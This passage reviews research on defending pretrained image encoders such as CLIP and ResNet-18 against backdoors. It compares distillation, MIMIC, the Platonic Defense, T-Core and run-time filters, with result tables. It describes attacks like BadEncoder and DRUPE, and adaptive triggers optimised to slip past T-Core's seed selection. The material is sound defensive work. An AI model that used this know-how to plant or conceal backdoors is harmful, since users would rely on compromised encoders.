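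Zhang and colleagues tested this method independently on ResNet-18 encoders pretrained on CIFAR10, with a three-layer head. They distilled each encoder using 20% of the user's images. Against BadEncoder and DRUPE, the ASR fell below 4% on STL10 and traffic signs, but clean accuracy also fell by 11 to 22 points. On house numbers, clean accuracy held up, but the ASR was still 32.32% for BadEncoder and 50.08% for DRUPE. Zhang and colleagues attribute the high ASR to the extra digits at the edges of these images, which may help the backdoor pass from teacher to student.

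*Mutual Information Guided Backdoor Mitigation for Pre-trained Encoders* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduces MIMIC, which always starts the student from random weights. It uses the suspect encoder as the teacher without fine-tuning it first, because the team found that fine-tuning on a small clean dataset reduced the teacher's accuracy and left much of the backdoor. The student learns to copy the teacher's final features and attention maps, with some layers weighted more than others.

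MIMIC sets these weights using mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If $F^l$ is the output of layer $l$ and $z$ the final embedding, its central theorem is

$$I(F^0;z)\le I(F^1;z)\le\dots\le I(F^{n-1};z)$$

The paper's justification, that an encoder's useful knowledge is mostly in its last layers, is weak. In an encoder without randomness, every layer fully determines the embedding, so the exact mutual information is the same at each layer. The measured increase probably reflects how easily the estimator can detect the relationship. The paper also reports almost no mutual information for triggered images, which is expected when an attack gives them all nearly the same embedding. The random start and the clean images explain the protection better than the theorem does.

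The MIMIC paper reports that the method greatly reduces the attack success rate with less than 5% of the clean data and outperforms seven other repairs. In Jin and colleagues' tests, however, Poison-then-Hide partly returned after more training on clean data.

Distillation may also work less well against optimised triggers. TransTroj and BadCLIP choose patterns that a clean encoder already represents similarly to the target, so a student that accurately copies the teacher's normal behaviour might respond to them too. A student that sees only a small fraction of the variety in CLIP's training data would also probably lose more accuracy than these small encoders did.

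### The Platonic Defense

Independently trained encoders often agree on which images are similar, even though their embeddings use different numbers. *The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses this agreement to detect and correct backdoored embeddings. It relies on the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that encoders converge on similar representations of the world as they become more capable. Suppose an image of a dog contains a trigger that makes a backdoored encoder represent it as a truck. Trusted encoders without the backdoor still represent it as a dog, and the disagreement suggests an attack.

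The defence runs every image through the suspect encoder and two trusted ones, by default DINOv2 and the SigLIP 2 image encoder. Another network, trained on clean ImageNet images, then compares the embeddings. It can work as a detector or a purifier.

The detector scores how unlikely the suspect embedding $z$ is, given the trusted embeddings $r$. Its ideal score is

$$E(z,r) = -\log p(z\mid r) + \psi(r)$$

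where $\psi$ depends only on the trusted embeddings. The purifier learns to remove random noise from clean embeddings with the help of $r$. When an image arrives, it moves the suspect embedding step by step towards one that fits the trusted encoders, and the user's classifier receives the corrected version.

Chen and colleagues prove that the ideal score is higher on average for mismatched embeddings than for matched ones, by at least the mutual information between $z$ and $r$. In the proof, however, a mismatched $z$ comes from a different image chosen at random, whereas a real attacker chooses the target. An encoder that represents buses as trucks differs much less from the trusted encoders than one that represents dogs as trucks, so the proof doesn't guarantee that the detector will catch every backdoor.

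The results on CLIP are strong. Chen and colleagues backdoored the B/16 version with Carlini and Terzis's attack and with BadCLIP, then tested the purifier in zero-shot use on ImageNet. Averaged over the two attacks, the ASR was 0.00%, and accuracy was 64.03% on clean images and 54.80% on triggered ones. The purifier therefore recovered the right class for more than half of the triggered images, rather than just replacing one wrong answer with another. As a detector, the method had an AUC of 0.95 against Carlini and Terzis's attack, so a triggered image would score higher than a clean one about 95% of the time.

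Chen and colleagues tested linear heads on a different encoder, an image-only ViT-B/16. Across seven attacks, including BadEncoder and DRUPE, purification cut the average ASR from 99.18% to 3.43% and raised accuracy on triggered images from 0.60% to 66.49%. Clean accuracy was 77.47%, slightly higher than without the defence.

The defence fails if the attacker can also fool the trusted encoders. The next table comes from a test with four trusted encoders, some of which the attacker had compromised.

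| Compromised encoders | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 0.0% |
| DINOv2 | 59.0% | 0.0% |
| SigLIP 2 | 32.7% | 25.7% |
| DINOv2 and SigLIP 2 | 4.3% | 70.3% |
| All four | 0.0% | 100.0% |

The purifier evidently depends much more on SigLIP 2 than on DINOv2, so having several references doesn't protect the user equally against losing any one of them.

A user who trusts two other encoders could instead build the classifier on one of those. Keeping the suspect encoder makes sense if it has an ability the others lack, for example because it is specialised for medical scans. But the trusted encoders may then represent such scans too poorly to correct its embeddings, and the purifier could remove the details that made the encoder worth keeping. Chen and colleagues tested only general photos.

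The defence requires considerable computation to run. Each image passes through three encoders, and purification runs the additional network repeatedly. A ten-step version needs 36 evaluations, and the default has 20 steps. The suspect encoder stays backdoored, so the defence has to run for as long as the system does. It suits frozen use, since full fine-tuning would change the embeddings and the user would have to retrain the purifier.

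### Why older defences fail with a frozen encoder

All these methods assume that the user has something trustworthy to start from. Zhang and colleagues designed T-Core, short for Trusted Core Bootstrapping, for a user who has only an untrusted encoder, an untrusted labelled dataset and enough memory to train a few layers. They consider three threats:

- **Encoder poisoning:** the backdoor is in the encoder and the user's data is clean.
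- **Dataset poisoning:** the encoder is clean, but someone has added triggered images to the user's training data, usually with the target label.
- **Adaptive poisoning:** both contain the same trigger, for example because one dishonest firm supplied both.

The user doesn't know which threat applies, if any. Two unrelated attackers could also poison the encoder and the data with different triggers.

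Many defences search the user's dataset for poisoned images. To test these defences, Zhang and colleagues attached a three-layer head to a clean ResNet-18 encoder and trained only the head on CIFAR10. Poisoned images with a visible patch made up 20% of the target class.

| Defence | Poisoned images removed | Clean images removed | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | n/a | 85.04% | 92.21% |
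| STRIP | 6.08% | 6.18% | 82.80% | 87.16% |
| Activation clustering | 71.92% | 5.61% | 82.88% | 76.02% |
| Spectral signatures | 49.76% | 37.19% | 78.33% | 59.24% |
| SPECTRE | 22.16% | 37.89% | 76.54% | 74.80% |
| ASSET | 32.16% | 1.23% | 84.28% | 64.68% |

Activation clustering found most of the poisoned images, but about 350 of the 1,250 remained, enough to keep the ASR at 76.02%. When the faint Blended trigger replaced the patch, activation clustering found none. A sixth method, confusion training, removed no poisoned images with either trigger, even though it and ASSET had 1,000 extra clean images.

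These methods look for differences that appear when a whole network trains on poisoned data. The network learns features specific to the trigger, so the poisoned images form a separate group in its last hidden layer. With a frozen encoder, the user's training changes only the head, not the embeddings it receives, so the poisoned images stay mixed with the clean ones.

Anti-Backdoor Learning fails for a related reason. It assumes that a network learns poisoned images fastest, so it picks the images with the lowest loss and trains the model to forget them. On traffic signs, none of the 392 images it picked were poisoned. Forgetting them cut clean accuracy from 77.51% to 46.70%, while the ASR fell only from 91.12% to 64.92%.

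Pruning did no better. One method removes the channels whose weights could most amplify a change in the input. In a classifier trained from scratch on poisoned data, these tend to be the channels that respond to the trigger, but Zhang and colleagues found no such clear link in an encoder backdoored with DRUPE. As they pruned more channels, accuracy and ASR fell together.

### How T-Core builds a trusted core

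T-Core looks for a few elements that are very likely to be clean, then extends them gradually. It has four stages:

1. **Choosing seed images.** T-Core first trains a head on all the data. Within each class, it groups the images by their representations at the encoder's output and at the head's first two layers, and keeps only those in the largest group at all three. It then ranks them by how many of their nearest neighbours stay the same. If $N_l(x)$ is the set of neighbours of image $x$ at layer $l$ and $D_k$ the images labelled as class $k$, the count is

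$$n(x)=|N_1(x)\cap N_2(x)\cap N_3(x)\cap D_k|$$

   The images with the highest counts, 1% of each class, become the seeds.

2. **Adding more images.** T-Core trains the head on the remaining data and, at the same time, on seeds with deliberately wrong labels. This is confusion training, which makes the head forget how to classify clean images. The lowest losses are a poor guide to poison because many clean images have them too, but nearly all the images with the highest losses are clean. T-Core adds these until it has 10% of the dataset.

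3. **Choosing channels.** It temporarily damages the encoder by changing only the normalisation parameters, which rescale each channel's output, until accuracy falls below 20%. It then searches for a multiplier between 0 and 1 for each channel that restores accuracy on the trusted images. The 10% of channels with the lowest multipliers count as untrusted. T-Core returns to the original encoder and resets these channels to random values.

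4. **Training the classifier.** It trains the reset channels and a new head on the trusted images, adds further images that the classifier fits easily, and repeats. Towards the end, it favours images whose loss drops least when a temporary copy trains on the data it hasn't yet accepted, because poisoned images tend to be easy to learn. It stops at 90% of the dataset and leaves out the rest.

For the first stage, suppose a bird photo has neighbours A, B, C and D at one layer, A, B, C and E at the next, and A, B, C and F at the last. If all of them are labelled "bird", its count is 3. A poisoned dog photo labelled "bird" may have bird neighbours at one layer and dog neighbours at another, which gives it a low count. This assumes that most images in every class are clean.

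T-Core changes up to a tenth of the encoder, so it lies between frozen use and full fine-tuning. It produces a cleaned encoder, but one adapted to the user's task.

### What T-Core achieved

Zhang and colleagues tested T-Core against five attacks on encoders and seven on datasets, and compared its stages with 14 earlier defences. The first stage selected no poisoned images in 212 of 225 tests. On CIFAR10, the 5,000 images trusted after the second stage included at most two poisoned ones for any dataset attack.

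The next table covers encoder poisoning, again with ResNet-18 encoders pretrained on CIFAR10. The user's data was clean, but T-Core ran without that information.

| Attack and task | Accuracy before | ASR before | Accuracy after | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder, STL10 | 76.58% | 98.51% | 55.23% | 4.29% |
| BadEncoder, traffic signs | 80.77% | 99.63% | 90.86% | 3.90% |
| BadEncoder, house numbers | 65.35% | 97.56% | 85.93% | 3.76% |
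| DRUPE, STL10 | 71.85% | 97.72% | 54.54% | 6.28% |
| DRUPE, traffic signs | 76.39% | 98.10% | 93.28% | 4.50% |
| DRUPE, house numbers | 72.99% | 92.71% | 87.27% | 6.47% |

T-Core also kept the attack success rate below 10% under dataset and adaptive poisoning. Its higher accuracy on traffic signs and house numbers comes from retraining part of the encoder on the user's task, which isn't possible in ordinary frozen use.

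The loss of about 20 points on STL10 is a serious drawback. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to the dataset's small size, only 5,000 labelled images. When they tested the channel stage separately, with data known to be clean, accuracy against BadEncoder was 76.26% and the ASR was 0.90%. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from treating the data as untrusted. A user who is confident that a small dataset is clean would do better to use only the channel repair.

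The test against five encoder attacks is also less demanding than it sounds, because one of them, CTRL, had an ASR of only 9.88% on STL10 and 6.54% on traffic signs before any defence. In those two cases, a low ASR after the repair is little evidence that the repair worked.

Zhang and colleagues then assumed an attacker who knew how T-Core chooses seeds and had both the encoder and the dataset. This attacker optimised a faint trigger to make images resemble the target class's seeds at several layers. When the trigger could change each pixel value by up to 4 out of 255, the ASR after T-Core was 5.65%. It rose to 13.42% with a limit of 8, when one poisoned image got into the trusted core as a seed, and to 21.49% with a limit of 12, when four did. With a limit of 16, 38 poisoned images got in and the defence failed, with an ASR of 92.52%.

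On CIFAR10, T-Core took just over 18 minutes and used 5.3 gigabytes of graphics memory. Many users can meet those requirements, although CLIP's encoders are much larger than a ResNet-18. Zhang and colleagues adapted the channel stage to vision transformers and reduced BadEncoder's ASR on one from 98.79% to 0.26%, while accuracy fell by about four points. They haven't tested it on CLIP and list zero-shot use as future work.

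### Filters that inspect each image

A run-time filter leaves the model unchanged and is meant to stop triggered images before they cause an error. It suits users who can't retrain anything, but false alarms matter more than in a one-off scan because each one rejects or alters a legitimate image.

SCALE-UP and IBD-PSC both assume that a backdoored prediction is unusually stable. SCALE-UP multiplies the pixel values and checks whether the predicted class stays the same, while IBD-PSC scales some of the model's parameters. Zhang and colleagues tested both on CIFAR10 classifiers with a frozen encoder.

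| Location of the backdoor | SCALE-UP: triggered / clean flagged | IBD-PSC: triggered / clean flagged |
|---|---|---|
| User's data (BadNets) | 92.80% / 33.98% | 0.00% / 3.38% |
| Encoder (BadEncoder) | 33.60% / 37.00% | 3.76% / 4.59% |
| Encoder (DRUPE) | 33.84% / 36.90% | 0.24% / 3.93% |
| Both (BadEncoder) | 53.04% / 38.60% | 50.64% / 3.96% |

When only the encoder had a backdoor, both filters flagged clean images slightly more often than triggered ones. A likely reason is that BadEncoder gives triggered images embeddings like those of real aeroplanes, the target class in this test, so the head's predictions are no more stable for triggered images than for real aeroplanes.

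DeDe (CVPR 2025) rejects images that its decoder can't reconstruct well from their embeddings. If a trigger makes the encoder represent a dog as a truck, for example, the reconstruction should look more like a truck than a dog.

This avoids the assumption about stable predictions, but clean images can also reconstruct badly because an embedding omits much of an image's detail. In Jin and colleagues' tests, DeDe rejected most clean images. Chen and colleagues found that it lowered the ASR but also removed most of the clean accuracy. These results agree, although both teams were testing DeDe as a rival to their own work, and its designers might have chosen a better threshold.

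### Finding and repainting the trigger

CLIPGuard, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's region-level filter, is for users who can send images to CLIP and read the embeddings but can't see the weights. It tries to remove the trigger from a suspicious image rather than reject the image.

It first divides the image into a grid, masks one cell at a time and measures how far the embedding moves:

$$\Delta_i = \|f(x^{(i)})-f(x)\|$$

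Here $x^{(i)}$ is the image with cell $i$ masked. A segmentation model then outlines the objects or patches around the most sensitive cells. For each outlined region $s$, CLIPGuard fills the area with plausible background to produce an image $\hat x_s$ and calculates

$$\text{score}(s)=\alpha\,\|f(\hat x_s)-f(x)\| + \beta\,\Delta\text{Sim}_s$$

$\Delta\text{Sim}_s$ is the average drop in similarity between the image and the captions that best matched it before repainting. If a patch in the corner makes CLIP match a dog photo with "truck", painting over the patch moves the embedding far and sharply reduces the match with "truck", so the score is high. CLIPGuard keeps the repainted version of any region that scores above a threshold, and stores the embeddings of earlier triggers to recognise them faster.

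The main object in a clean photo can behave much like a trigger. Painting over a dog, for example, also moves the embedding and reduces the match with "dog". The filter assumes that a trigger has a disproportionate effect for its size, and the user has to set thresholds that separate triggers from ordinary objects. At least one threshold depends on the dataset, so the method is harder to use without sample images than its description as fully black-box suggests.

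Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested it on poisoned CLIP B/16 encoders, with zero-shot classifiers and with linear heads on the frozen encoder. The tasks were STL10 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Their best reported values are an ASR of 1.05% and clean accuracy of 86.34%, so typical results are worse. Clean accuracy seems low for such easy tasks. In *BadEncoder*'s tests, zero-shot CLIP reached 94.60% on STL10, so either the poisoning or the filter probably lowers accuracy by several points.

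The method also needs many more runs of the encoder. With a 7 by 7 grid, for example, the first stage alone would take 50 runs per image, including one for the original. Searching only the sensitive areas cuts the segmentation work by 60% to 90%, but larger images also need a diffusion model to fill the gaps. This much computation may be acceptable for checking occasional uploads, but would be hard to fit into a system that must respond immediately, such as a car's camera. The method may also have no single region to repaint if a faint trigger is spread over the whole image.
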